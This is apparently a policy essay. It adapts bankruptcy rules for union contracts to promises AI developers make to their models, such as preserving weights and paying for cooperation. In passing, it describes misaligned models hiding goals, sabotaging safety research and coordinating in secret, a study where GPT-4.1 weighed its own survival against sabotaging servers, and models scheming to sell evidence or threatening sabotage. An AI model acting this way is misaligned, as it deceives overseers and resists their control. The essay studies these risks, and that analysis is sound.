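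The flight attendants' union objected, arguing in a filing quoted by Fortune (2026) that the sale agreement protected customers' privacy although most of the sensitive data was about employees. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly*, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) listed payroll records, tax forms and personnel data going back to 1986. They are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that supported the union in court. They pointed out that even if Google promised not to identify the people in the data, neither the union nor the workers could enforce that promise under contract law.

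Section 1113 was little help here, because it governs changes to a union contract, not the sale of a company's files. But the union already had lawyers in the case and could speak for people who no longer worked for Spirit. According to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026), the union had won enough by November 9 to withdraw its objection. Google agreed to leave out medical records, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, would check that the remaining data no longer identified anyone. Other unions dropped their objections too, and Judge Lane approved the sale on November 17.

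Spirit's banker had told the court in August that the data contained no personally identifiable information. That is hard to reconcile with the list of records that Google later agreed to exclude, unless he meant the data after processing. Without an objection, the court might have had little reason to look further. The assessor also partly addresses the complaint about enforcement, because the assessor's check does not depend on workers suing Google. The check offers less protection if someone finds a way to identify people years later, after others have copied the data.

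### Repairs proposed in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed changes to Section 1113 several times. The most detailed public analysis is the Congressional Research Service report on H.R. 3652, which Representative John Conyers and Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored in 2007. The bill's stated reason was that workers invest years in a single company and cannot spread that risk. The table lists the bill's main limits on what a company could ask for. The first three objections draw on the report.

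| Proposed change | The law as it stands | The case against |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts may last at most two years after the reorganization plan takes effect | No limit. One judge accepted a five-year wage cut without a snap-back, partly because the union had not asked for one | The company may need deeper cuts to save enough in two years, or may fail because it cannot get them |
| Cuts may be "no more than the minimal savings" that let the company leave bankruptcy without a likely liquidation | Cuts must be "necessary", which courts read strictly or loosely | A company that opens with its minimum has nothing to concede, and courts might still disagree about the standard |
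| Union workers may not bear too much of the burden compared with other groups, including managers | The proposal must treat everyone fairly, and judges look at the whole picture | Judges might require matching cuts for managers. One judge had allowed raises for supervisors who earned less than the people they supervised |
| Rejection becomes difficult if executives are to receive incentive pay | Judges can consider managers' pay when they assess fairness | A struggling company may have to pay more to keep managers it needs |
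| Judges must consider the union's past concessions | In American's case, Judge Lane looked only at the current contract | Past sacrifices do not make the current contract affordable |

The bill would also have settled the disputes over damages and strikes in the unions' favor.

The objection to the two-year limit is strong. In the earlier example, each dollar of hourly pay costs the foundry $1 million a year. To save $12 million in total, the foundry would have to cut pay by $3 an hour over four years, but by $6 an hour over two, which would bring a $25 wage down to $19. Spirit's pilots chose a longer deal. If the airline had left bankruptcy in 2026, the limit would have stopped it from proposing cuts that ran into 2029. A required snap-back would protect workers from needlessly long cuts with less risk to the company.

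The proposal on past concessions is easier to defend. American Airlines workers made concessions in 2003 that did not count in 2012. If concessions made before a bankruptcy don't count during it, a union has a reason to refuse them, even though they may save the company.

The Congressional Research Service thought the bill might produce more agreements and fewer rejections. It also warned that longer negotiations and heavier burdens could make some companies choose liquidation.

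Congress did not pass H.R. 3652 or the similar bills that followed. The latest, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would also require a judge choosing between bidders in a sale to consider how far each would preserve jobs and retirees' benefits. That could have helped Bethlehem's retirees if another bidder had been willing to pay for their insurance. Creditors would receive less whenever the judge chose a bidder that kept more jobs but offered less money.

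Stricter tests or higher priority would have done little for Spirit's workers once the airline had run out of cash. To pay them, a law would have to put their claims ahead of those of the lenders who financed the bankruptcy, or make the company set money aside while it still had some. If lenders were paid only after 17,000 employees, fewer would lend to a bankrupt airline, and some airlines that might have recovered would close sooner. Setting money aside avoids that problem but ties up cash that a struggling company could use to stay in business.

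## Which promises to AI systems a law could cover, and who would speak for them

Spirit's laid-off employees could file claims against the airline, and their unions represented them in court, but an AI system could not file a claim because the law treats it as the property of the company that built it. Several researchers have proposed that AI developers make promises to their systems and keep them. Their main reason is human safety, though some also think AI systems may have interests that matter in themselves.

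### Why anyone would promise an AI system something

Developers cannot yet reliably tell whether a trained model has the goals they intended. The proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, concerns a model that hides its own goals while doing some of its developer's safety research. Such a model might sabotage the research to keep people from discovering those goals. But it has few better options than a deal, because it is too weak to have more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining lasting control, and the developer will soon replace it with a more capable model that may not share its goals.

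Under the deal, the model would reveal its aims, stop any sabotage, report security holes it knew about, and explain any secret signals its copies use to coordinate. The developer would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for the model's interests, and the model and the trustees could spend it on anything harmless. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept its side of the deal. That could take years, and the developer would have to keep the model and the records of its work until then.

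Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle is that people may struggle to make a promise the model can believe. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a scheme that came out of a discussion with Gabriel Weil, a law professor. The developer signs separate contracts with several people the model trusts, agreeing to pay them if the model is safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. In return, each person agrees to recommend publicly that the model cooperate, so both sides have an obligation. Each person also promises the model that they will spend the money as it asks. A court could enforce the contracts but not these personal promises, so the scheme depends on finding people who keep their word. Nardo lists 16 candidates and suggests adding more from other countries.

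In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring basic injury suits themselves, as corporations can. They use a simple game in which people and an AI system each decide whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points, and if both do, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack would not help, because after a breach there might be no one left to enforce it. But enforceable contracts would allow many small trades, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the long-term gains could make peace worth more than a successful attack. Nardo doubts that legislatures and courts would grant such rights in time.

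Some readers of Nardo's post objected to any bargaining with AI systems. One, Stephen Fowler, worried that it would give the systems another way to manipulate people, and that individual researchers might start making deals on their own. A law could reduce the second risk by protecting only promises that the developer's board had approved.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made more modest promises. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the *weights* of every model that it releases publicly or uses heavily internally. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and it cannot run without them. Anthropic will keep them for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It also promised to interview each model about its preferences when retiring it, but did not commit to acting on them. The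 blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond what any other AI lab had visibly done by November 2025.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior the company wants its models to have, includes a slightly different version of this promise. It makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and adds that the company will try to keep the weights safe if Anthropic ceases to exist. The document also lists the company's obligations to Claude, but most are promises to try, such as trying to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it.

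In December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* documentation still referred to "long-term preservation of model weights" and pointed readers to the 2025 commitments. Anthropic had already retired eight models that year, so the promise covers a growing number of models.

Anthropic has sometimes gone further than it promised. Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked in its interview for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model, and the company acted on both requests. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users. The model had asked for a way to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays for at least three months. But Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* states that the company was not committing to do the same for every model.

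### What bankruptcy could do to each promise

Anthropic's promises may not be contracts, because no one clearly gave anything specific in return. But if a court treated all of these promises as executory contracts, the danger in each case would depend on what the developer has to do to keep the promise.

| Promise | What the developer has to do | What bankruptcy could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for cooperating | Pay a sum of money, perhaps years later | Any unpaid part becomes a general unsecured claim |
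| Preserving a model | Store its weights securely | The company sells the weights, or deletes them to save money |
| Acting on a model's stated wishes | Keep spending staff time and computing power | The company stops, and a court can hardly put a price on the loss |

A promise of money most resembles an ordinary debt. Suppose a developer promises $10 million, pays $4 million to an independent foundation, and then fails. If unsecured creditors get 10 cents on the dollar, the foundation keeps its $4 million and collects $600,000 of the remaining $6 million. Under Weil's scheme, the people who signed the contracts could file claims like any other party to a contract. But any money they received would legally belong to them, so if one of them went bankrupt, that person's creditors could take it.

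Anthropic called preserving weights a low-cost step, so storage costs are unlikely to be the main problem. The newest models may be the most valuable property a failed developer has. The company can usually sell them free of most claims, as Bethlehem Steel sold its mills, and the buyer would not have to honor the seller's promise to preserve the weights. A buyer that paid for exclusive use of a model might also insist that the seller keep no copy. Old models may have no buyer, and a trustee closing the company would have little reason to keep paying to store them.

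Damages cannot replace a model's weights once every copy is gone. Deleting them could also defeat a promise to pay the model, since no one could later examine it to find out whether it had earned the payment. The law would therefore have to protect the weights and records as well as the money.

As worded, Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would still apply in Chapter 11, because the company would still exist. In a liquidation, the promise would end when the weights were most at risk, leaving only the company's commitment to "try" to preserve them.

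A bankrupt company would probably first drop its promises to act on a model's wishes. Anthropic has explained that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with the number it serves, and a bankrupt company would struggle to justify that cost to its creditors. Many of these promises are also too vague for a judge to enforce. It is easier to establish whether a company deleted a file than whether it gave a model's interests "appropriate weight".

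### Coverage, registration and a cap

Section 1113 can rely on labor law's definition of a union contract, and an independent union has normally negotiated the contract. An AI developer trains the other party to the deal and may also write the terms and choose the representative, which makes abuse easy. For example, a failing developer might owe its creditors $500 million, and in its last month its managers might promise one of its models $100 million, payable to a foundation run by their friends. If the law protected that promise, the managers would have moved $100 million beyond the creditors' reach.

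A statute could start by covering an *AI-directed commitment*, a developer's promise to benefit an AI system or serve its goals, only if the developer had agreed to do something specific that a judge could check, such as paying a stated sum or preserving certain weights and records. It would exclude general statements of care. It should also exclude any promise to release a model or let it run without supervision, because creditors' money should not pay for something that endangers the public.

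The definition would also have to specify who or what the promise benefits. A union contract covers a known group of workers, but a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. The simplest rule is to count one promise per set of weights, which a digital fingerprint can identify, so that running more copies does not create more claims.

The developer would also have to record the promise in a public register well before becoming insolvent. The entry would include the terms, the model's fingerprint, the maximum cost, the representative's name and the board's approval. Anyone who lent to the company afterward could look up the promise, just as lenders can now look up public notices of other lenders' rights in a borrower's collateral. If a promise concerned security weaknesses, the register could show its cost and keep the details sealed.

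A waiting period of one year before the bankruptcy filing seems reasonable, because the Bankruptcy Code already allows the recovery of some payments made to insiders during that year. It would exclude an honest deal made eight months before an unexpected collapse, so the judge might accept a late entry if the company could prove that it was solvent at the time and that someone independent had negotiated for the model.

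The statute could also make a one-sided promise like Anthropic's enforceable once it is registered. Developers might then promise less, since a company may be willing to announce a goal on its website but hesitate to enter it in a register that its lenders read.

Finally, a cap on the amount of promises paid in full would limit what other creditors could lose. Suppose a developer has $400 million left to pay $2 billion in unsecured claims, and $20 million of those claims are registered promises to AI systems. If all creditors share equally, each gets 20 cents on the dollar. If the law required the company to pay the promises in full, the other creditors would still get about 19 cents. But if the promises made up $200 million of the claims, the others would get only about 11 cents. A cap of 1 percent of the company's unsecured debts would keep their loss to about 1 cent on the dollar.

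Some promises don't fix the amount owed in advance. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that developers compensate AI systems that are harmed by helping people, especially if the systems were deceived. The payment would depend on how much the system lost by helping and how much people benefited, which investigators might work out only years later. A developer could still register such a promise if it set a maximum payment.

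The cap would also limit what the law could achieve. According to Redwood Research, a model with a real chance of taking over might want a substantial share of control over the future. Creditors could never accept a cap high enough to cover that, so the law would be useful mainly for weaker systems that would settle for much less.

### Who would speak for the AI system

Workers choose their union and can replace it, and the union can sue. An AI system would need a representative with the legal power to sue, such as an individual trustee, a foundation or a court-appointed committee.

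A trustee could act quickly, and everyone would know who was responsible. Weil's scheme is a looser version that uses several people in case one proves unreliable. In a comment on Nardo's post, Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI governance, asked what would stop the developer from bankrupting one of these people or quietly settling with them. She suggested insurance, escrow, or trustees who would lose their own assets if they betrayed either side.

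A foundation could represent many models, build expertise, and negotiate promises long before any bankruptcy. Redwood Research favors one because the AI system would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the developer. But a foundation that depends on the developer for money and board members may be slow to oppose it. Redwood Research also admits that the legal system is not set up to bind trustees to serve an AI system's interests, and that the United States may not be the best place to establish one.

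A court-appointed committee, like the one Section 1114 provides for retirees not covered by a union contract, would be more independent of the developer, and the estate could pay its lawyers. But the court would appoint it only after the bankruptcy had begun. Retirees can tell their committee what they need, while a committee for an AI system would depend heavily on the company for records of the model's requests.

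The best representative is probably a foundation named in the register, which the court could replace if the foundation had a conflict of interest. Such conflicts are likely. For example, a buyer might want a developer's newest model but not want to store ten retired ones. A foundation representing all eleven could give up the retired models' storage to get better terms for the new one. Century Brass's union had the same conflict between its active workers and retirees. The solution there, a separate representative for the retirees, could also work for retired models.

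Someone would also have to check that the representative was acting in the model's interests. Union members can check their leaders by voting, as Northwest's flight attendants did when they rejected two deals their leaders had accepted. A model's approval of a settlement would be a less reliable check, because the developer controls the model's training and could train it to give up its claims. Even without such training, the approval might be unreliable. Anthropic cautions that a model's answers in interviews may be biased by the context and by how much it trusts the company.

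These answers are hard to interpret, as evidence about retirement shows. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models object strongly to their retirement and newer ones much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic may also simply have trained them to object less, since it has described training models to respond more positively to retirement as part of the solution. In either case, a recent model's calm answer would be weak evidence that it doesn't object to losing a protection.

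The representative should therefore rely mainly on what the model asked for when the developer registered the promise. If the representative needed to ask the model again, it should use the original weights, because the company might have retrained the model since. A judge should have to approve any settlement, after giving outside groups a chance to object. In Spirit's data sale, a union's objection led to an independent assessor and a list of records that Google could not have.

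### Human responsibility and control

Pope Leo XIV raised a more basic objection when he spoke to AI scientists in October 2026. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). For instance, a developer might blame its system for a harmful decision and leave the victims to sue the system, a legal person with little money.

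That is a serious objection to letting AI systems sign contracts and own property, but it is weaker if a human or a foundation holds the right instead. US states already let people leave money in trust for a pet's care, and a human can enforce the trust without the animal becoming a legal person. Raphael Roche, another commenter on Nardo's post, predicted that courts would still come to see such representation as implying a kind of personhood, like that of a child or a corporation. Congress could reduce that risk by stating in the law that the right belongs to the representative.

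Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is more concerned about control. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that AI systems are not conscious, and that rights and personhood would make them much harder to contain. Even some supporters of AI rights accept that people must be able to turn these systems off. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI system offline for a time without permanent harm. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the methods courts already use to balance competing rights would allow an off-switch. A registered promise to pay money or store weights would give AI systems less than either paper proposes, and the developer could still shut the model down.

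But Suleyman also objects to training models to think that they may deserve protection. A public register could teach them this, because developers train models on public text. Redwood Research hopes models will learn about its proposed foundation in the same way. A promise made for a model's own welfare at least raises the possibility that the model is conscious, while a payment for revealing security holes need not, so Congress might reasonably cover safety deals first.

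To meet the Pope's concern, the statute should also provide that no promise to an AI system reduces what the developer owes to people its system has harmed. The developer should not be able to defend itself by showing that the model or its representative agreed to take the risk.

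## When a court could release the developer, and whether the promise would still be believed

A public register would show which promises to AI systems the law protects and who can enforce them. A bankrupt developer could still ask a judge to release it from a promise, so the law would need rules for handling such requests. No published bill or academic paper appears to propose any, so the rules suggested here are adapted from those for union contracts.

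The nearest proposals concern the legal status of AI systems rather than what happens when a developer fails. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts and own property. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an entity that the state would try out in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under special rules. Other lawmakers want to rule out AI personhood, which AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* criticizes. A right held by a human trustee or a foundation should be compatible with either approach.

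### The proposal and the records

Under Section 1113, a company must make its proposal to the union and give the union the information it needs to evaluate the proposal. VMR Contractors lost because it had made its only proposal to a pension fund, and Mesaba lost partly because it withheld its financial model from its unions. A developer would likewise have to negotiate with the representative named in the register.

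Disclosure would be more complicated than it is for a union, which mostly needs accounts and forecasts. The AI system's representative would also have to know how many copies of the weights exist, who holds them, whether the company has retrained the model, and which records of its work survive. The developer may not be sure what it owns. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that AI assets may combine a company's own code and data with datasets, weights and services that belong to others. The law should therefore make the developer produce an inventory soon after filing. The judge could keep parts of it confidential, such as any security holes the model had reported.

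The developer should also have to stop using the promise to get a model's cooperation while asking the judge to cancel it. Otherwise, the model could keep cooperating in return for a payment the developer was trying to avoid.

### When a change would be necessary

Courts never agreed on what "necessary" means in Section 1113, and the judges in Dawson's sample approved every request they decided. Many of the workers in such cases could strike. An AI system's representative could not call a strike, so it would depend more on the judge, and a word as vague as "necessary" would give it little protection. A law that lists the changes a developer may ask for would be safer.

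For a promise of money, the first of these should be a delay. Redwood Research expects most of the payment to stay in escrow for years anyway, so postponing it would make little difference to many models, though it would matter to a model that strongly prefers to have its money soon. The developer could ask for a smaller payment only if it showed that a delay would not be enough. That should be rare if protected promises are capped at 1 percent of unsecured debts. A developer with $2 billion in unsecured debts could have at most $20 million in protected promises, and it would have to explain why its survival depended on that $20 million.

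Any reduction should come with a snap-back, which Wheeling-Pittsburgh's proposal lacked. Suppose the developer owes $10 million in 2030 and can show that it can afford only $4 million. The judge could reduce the payment to $4 million but require the other $6 million if the company's revenue recovers to a stated level by 2033. Workers notice if their pay does not go back up, but the developer may have retired the model by 2033, so the representative would need a right to see the company's accounts until the snap-back expired.

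A judge can't order a compromise on preserving a model's weights, since the developer either keeps them or loses them. The developer should be able to transfer them to another custodian for storage, but not to delete them while a suitable custodian is willing to take them.

The representative should also be able to refuse a proposal for good cause, such as having offered another change that would save as much. The developer would have to prove that the representative lacked good cause. According to ABI's summary, Bruno's Supermarkets could not reject its union contracts because it failed to show that the union lacked good cause.

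### While the judge decides

Section 1113 keeps a union contract in force until the judge rules, although "emergency" cuts reduced Almac's workers' pay for almost a year. A promise of money to an AI system may not fall due during the bankruptcy case. The more urgent danger is that the company will delete the weights, retrain the only copy, or throw away the records needed to tell whether the model earned its payment. The bankruptcy filing should automatically forbid these actions, as it already halts creditors' lawsuits. In an emergency, the judge could postpone a payment but not allow a deletion. Any payment due during the case would rank as an administrative expense, like retirees' insurance under Section 1114.

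The freeze might also make the bankruptcy safer. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a study of how language models behave when their survival is at stake, includes a scenario in which the company running an AI system has gone bankrupt. The system can follow the administrator's plan or overload valuable servers to make them look much less valuable and efficient than they are. In the published example, GPT-4.1 openly chose to follow the plan, but it cited the importance of its own survival to justify a separate "inner choice". This is weak evidence about real systems because it was a role-play that offered sabotage as an option. Still, a misaligned model has more reason to take risks if it expects the company to delete it, and a failing developer may be losing the staff who would notice sabotage.

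Section 1113 lets a company change the contract on its own if the judge misses the deadline for ruling. That rule would be even more dangerous for a model, because a company could delete the weights on the first day after the deadline. For AI systems, the promise should instead remain in force until the judge rules. The representative might then stall, so the judge should be free to rule without waiting for the representative.

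### Sales and liquidations

Union contracts are most vulnerable when a company sells its business or closes. Even a successor clause helps only until a judge lets the seller reject it. ABI lists a 2010 case in which a bankrupt hospital asked to drop only the successor clauses from its contracts with two unions, which suggests that such clauses hinder sales.

Bethlehem's steelworkers negotiated a new contract because the buyer needed their skills. An AI model's skills are in its weights, so a buyer gets those skills without the model's agreement. The law would therefore have to require whoever buys the weights to keep an unaltered copy and the related records, or to give both to a custodian. Unlike Section 1113, this rule should also apply in Chapter 7, because Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does.

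The buyer would not take over the seller's promises to pay money, so the duty should not reduce the price much. Some buyers would object to any copy outside their control. To address that objection, the law could require the custodian to keep its copy sealed and run it only with a court's permission.

Existing law may already offer a partial substitute. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, Section 365(n) lets a licensee keep using intellectual property after the bankrupt owner rejects the license. A developer could license a sealed copy of a model to a foundation in advance, and the foundation might keep its rights if the developer went bankrupt. But this works only if model weights count as "intellectual property" under the Bankruptcy Code, which Baker Donelson treats as the key question for AI licenses.

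### Why a strike has no safe equivalent

Some of the protection that union workers have in bankruptcy comes from outside Section 1113. UT Law CLE's training slides for practicing lawyers describe the position after a contract is rejected as "governed by economic leverage". Workers at Briggs Transportation and Wheeling-Pittsburgh used that leverage by going on strike.

An AI system usually can't strike effectively, because if it refuses to work, its developer can retrain it, go back to an earlier version, or use a different model. A developer that can do none of these things has lost control of the system, which is a much more serious problem than an unpaid debt.

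A hidden refusal would be worse, because a model that deliberately did poor safety research when the developer had not paid would be doing what the deal was meant to prevent. Threatening sabotage unless it was paid would be blackmail, which Stephen Fowler warned about in his comments on Nardo's proposal. In ordinary contract law, one side's serious breach generally frees the other side from its own duties. A law on promises to AI systems could not follow that rule, because people need a model to stay safe even after its developer has broken a promise.

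A model could still object openly. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, in some cases offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behavior no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish did. The representative could learn from such an objection that something was wrong, but it would not put pressure on the developer, which could listen and carry on.

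A developer that breaks a promise also risks its reputation, because later models may learn about it from news reports and refuse to deal with the company. Redwood Research thinks a record of kept promises would make future offers more believable, and a healthy company has reason to protect that record. A bankrupt company may never train another model, and its creditors gain nothing from its good name once they have been paid. The broken promise would harm other developers, whose models would read about the case, and the public, if those models then refused to reveal dangerous behavior. That is a good reason for a law, since neither group would have a say in the bankruptcy and the creditors would not take this harm into account.

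In the foundry example, rejecting the contract could cost the company money through a strike and the workers' claim for damages. For an AI promise, the cost of a strike has to be left out, so the law would have to rely on a higher priority in payment, a duty on the buyer, or money that the developer sets aside before it fails.

### What each protection is worth

Suppose a developer promises a payment of *B*. The chance that the developer goes bankrupt before paying is *p*, and the chance that it then gets out of the promise is *r*. If it does, the representative recovers a share *d* of what it was owed. The expected value of the promise is:

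(1 − p)B + p[(1 − r)B + r·d·B]

The first part covers the case in which the developer stays solvent and pays. The second covers bankruptcy, in which the representative gets either the full amount or the share *d*. The formula simplifies to B[1 − p·r·(1 − d)], so the expected loss is B·p·r·(1 − d). The table assumes a promise of $10 million and a 20 percent chance of bankruptcy, both invented figures.

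| Legal protection | Chance of rejection (r) | Share recovered (d) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bankruptcy rules | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.838B, or $8.38 million |
| Stricter test for rejection | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.946B, or $9.46 million |
| Same lenient test, better ranking | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.946B, or $9.46 million |
| Full priority | Any | 1 | B, or $10 million |

A much stricter test for rejection is worth the same here as raising the recovery from 10 to 70 cents on the dollar. The labor cases suggest that Congress could more easily improve the recovery. Judges have seldom refused large companies' requests to reject union contracts, even under the stricter 1984 test. If they approved every request to reject an AI promise, *r* would be 1 and the strict test would add nothing. Courts have been much firmer about the order of payment, as *Jevic* showed. But a claim with full priority is paid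 in full only if enough money is left, and there may not be enough for Spirit's workers.

Full priority would also come at the other creditors' expense. In this example, it adds $1.62 million to the promise's expected value compared with the ordinary rules, and the other creditors lose the same amount. The developer could instead make up for the risk by promising about $11.9 million under the ordinary rules. Redwood Research suggests raising offers in this way but cautions that an implausibly high offer may be less believable.

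The formula does not work when money can't replace what was promised. Suppose a judge values a promise to preserve a model at $1 million and gives the claim full priority. The company pays a foundation $1 million and deletes the weights. According to the formula, *d* is 1 and the promise has kept its full value, but the foundation cannot buy the model back.

A promise to preserve a model's weights fails only if every copy is lost. Suppose the developer has a 20 percent chance of going bankrupt and, if it does, a 30 percent chance of losing or deleting its copy. The promise then has a 6 percent chance of failing. If a separate custodian holds another copy, with an independent 5 percent chance of losing it, the risk falls to 0.3 percent. But a second copy also gives thieves a second target, and a stolen copy of a capable, misaligned model could be very dangerous. The custodian would need security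 as good as the developer's, which could cost far more than the storage.

### Money in a trust

A developer could also pay the $10 million to an independent trustee while it was still solvent. A bankruptcy estate contains the company's property, so money the company has really given away is normally out of its creditors' reach. No judge would have to decide whether a cut was necessary, and the developer would not have to wait for Congress to pass a law.

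The trust's terms would affect how much of the money creditors could claim. Morgan Lewis notes that the bankruptcy estate includes virtually all of a company's legal and equitable interests. If the developer could take the money back whenever it liked, its creditors probably could too. If it was entitled to a refund only when the model had broken the deal, the creditors could claim that refund but not money the model had earned. A bankruptcy trustee can also recover some gifts that a company made while insolvent in the two years before filing, so a trust set up shortly before filing might be undone.

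*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar device for making a US promise to hold back in AI development credible to other countries. It finds that if the money comes back on a fixed date, the government can wait until then. A developer could do the same by dragging out the investigation into whether its model had cooperated. Any refund should therefore depend on a finding against the model, not on a fixed date. According to the paper, a politically feasible sum would also probably do little to influence a country that expects enormous gains from powerful AI. Losing $10 million might have just as little influence on a large developer.

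The main drawback of a trust is that it ties up cash. A commenter on Nardo's post who proposed an escrow account admitted that paying in advance would discourage some developers from making promises, and suggested investing the money in an index fund until it was due. A young company might still prefer to spend the $10 million on computing power.

But a trust handles uncertainty better than an unpaid claim does. Workers earn their wages day by day, whereas it may take years to find out whether a model kept its side of the deal. Bankruptcy judges can estimate the value of uncertain claims so that a case can end. If a judge thought there was a 60 percent chance that the model had cooperated, a $10 million promise might become a $6 million claim, even though the model should get either the full amount or nothing. A trustee can hold the whole $10 million until the investigation is over.

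For promises of money, a trust is better than a Section 1113-style test because it avoids the rejection hearing. But a trust cannot bind a buyer or stop a company from deleting the evidence that the investigation needs, so a law is more useful for protecting weights and records. If Congress were willing to pass only part of such a law, the freeze on deletion and the buyer's duty would probably do more good than a new test for rejection.

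### Creditors, workers and victims

The obvious objection to giving AI promises priority is that people would recover less money. Lenders could check the register before deciding whether to lend, and the cap would limit their losses, but laid-off employees have no such choice. The priority for their wages is capped, and it would be hard to defend a law that paid an AI system's foundation in full while engineers lost part of their back pay. Workers' wages and benefits should be paid before promises to AI systems.

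People harmed by the developer's systems should also be compensated before the developer pays what it promised to AI systems. The system owed payment might even be the one that caused the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most of the AI startups it examined and leave victims with only partial compensation. The largest developers have grown a lot since then, but a smaller one could still fail in this way.

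After a large accident, wages and victims' claims would be paid first, so there might be almost nothing left to pay what was promised to an AI system. A trust that the developer had funded years earlier would still hold its money, and victims would understandably resent that. The trust's terms could cancel the payment if the model had caused the harm deliberately.

### Slow courts

Judges have to decide Section 1113 cases quickly, but appeals can take much longer. Century Brass's union waited eleven months to win its appeal. An AI model could be retired during a wait that long, and Anthropic retired eight models in 2026. Josh Snider, another commenter on Nardo's post, thought an AI takeover would probably come before the courts could settle a dispute over such a contract. He suggested leaving disputes to a future superintelligent system, which he hoped would be aligned with human values.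 Redwood Research mentions a similar way to settle the exact terms of a deal.

That would be hard to combine with bankruptcy. Creditors need to know how much the company owes before they can vote on a plan, so they could not leave the amount open for a system that does not yet exist. It would be better to rely on courts as little as possible. The freeze on deletion would begin with the filing, and the buyer's duty would apply to every sale, so neither would depend on a judge deciding what was necessary.

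Developers can also avoid the problem by paying sooner. If a model reports a security hole and engineers confirm it the same week, the developer can pay at once, and a later bankruptcy matters much less. Slow courts are mainly a problem for promises about conduct that nobody can check yet.

### A model that cannot check the law

A bankruptcy law can make a model more willing to cooperate only if the model believes that the law and the offer are real. In response to Nardo's proposal, Mikhail Samin objected that a model can't easily tell whether a developer has signed a contract or is faking the model's surroundings. Developers often test models by putting them in invented situations, a practice Transformer compares to crying wolf.

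This doubt can matter more than bankruptcy. Suppose a model assigns a 50 percent chance to the $10 million offer being real. Under the ordinary rules in the table, it would value the offer at half of $8.38 million, or $4.19 million. Full priority would raise that to $5 million. If the developer instead raised the model's confidence from 50 to 60 percent, the offer would be worth $5.03 million with no change in bankruptcy law.

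Developers could make their promises more believable by binding themselves to tell the truth on certain occasions. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes that a company reserve a pair of markers for statements it guarantees are not deliberate lies. Only designated staff could use them, the company would filter them out of users' messages, and a compliance officer would publish a report every quarter. The policy would allow exceptions, such as tests of models that the company had trained not to trust the markers.

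Forethought also points out that no law prevents people from defrauding AI systems. A statute could fill a small part of that gap by making it illegal to tell a model, between such markers, that a registered promise exists when it does not. Forethought recognizes that a broader ban on lying to models would interfere with safety tests, but this one would still let researchers invent almost any other situation.

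A federal law would also leave more public evidence than a private contract. Models would find it in court rulings, news reports and legal scholarship, and it would be hard to fake all of that convincingly. In a reply to Samin, Nardo similarly argued that a lab can easily fake an email containing a promise but would have more trouble faking a live video call, and that a model working freely on the internet sees too much for its developer to invent. David Manheim answered that this freedom would make the model harder to monitor. A public court record should help without giving the model more freedom, but it would take years to build up, so the first models to rely on the law would have few decided cases to learn from.

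### A model that does not keep its side

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It by researchers at the AI safety institute MIRI, argues that people should not make deals with an AI that may become superintelligent. It argues that nobody could punish a superintelligent AI for breaking its word, that training is unlikely to give it anything like a human sense of honor, and that people can't tell a sincere promise from a false one. The essay compares them to someone buying a used car for $8,000 who can't tell a working car, worth $10,000, from a broken one worth nothing. The purchase makes sense only if at least 80 percent of the cars work, and a dishonest dealer who notices the buyer's ignorance will bring out a broken one.

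Bankruptcy law cannot solve this problem, because it makes only the developer's side of the deal more reliable. But the essay accepts that weaker AI systems may keep their deals, and Redwood Research's proposal is for systems too weak to have much chance of taking over. The law could limit the risk further by protecting a payment for cooperation only if the payment depends on someone checking what the model did. The developer would then owe nothing to a model that had lied, but might already have relied on its work.

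More reliable payment could also encourage models to scheme. Transformer gives the example of a developer that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has been scheming. A model might respond by scheming more and keeping the evidence to sell. A law that made payment more certain would strengthen this incentive. A developer could reduce it by paying only for evidence of scheming that happened before the model learned of the offer.
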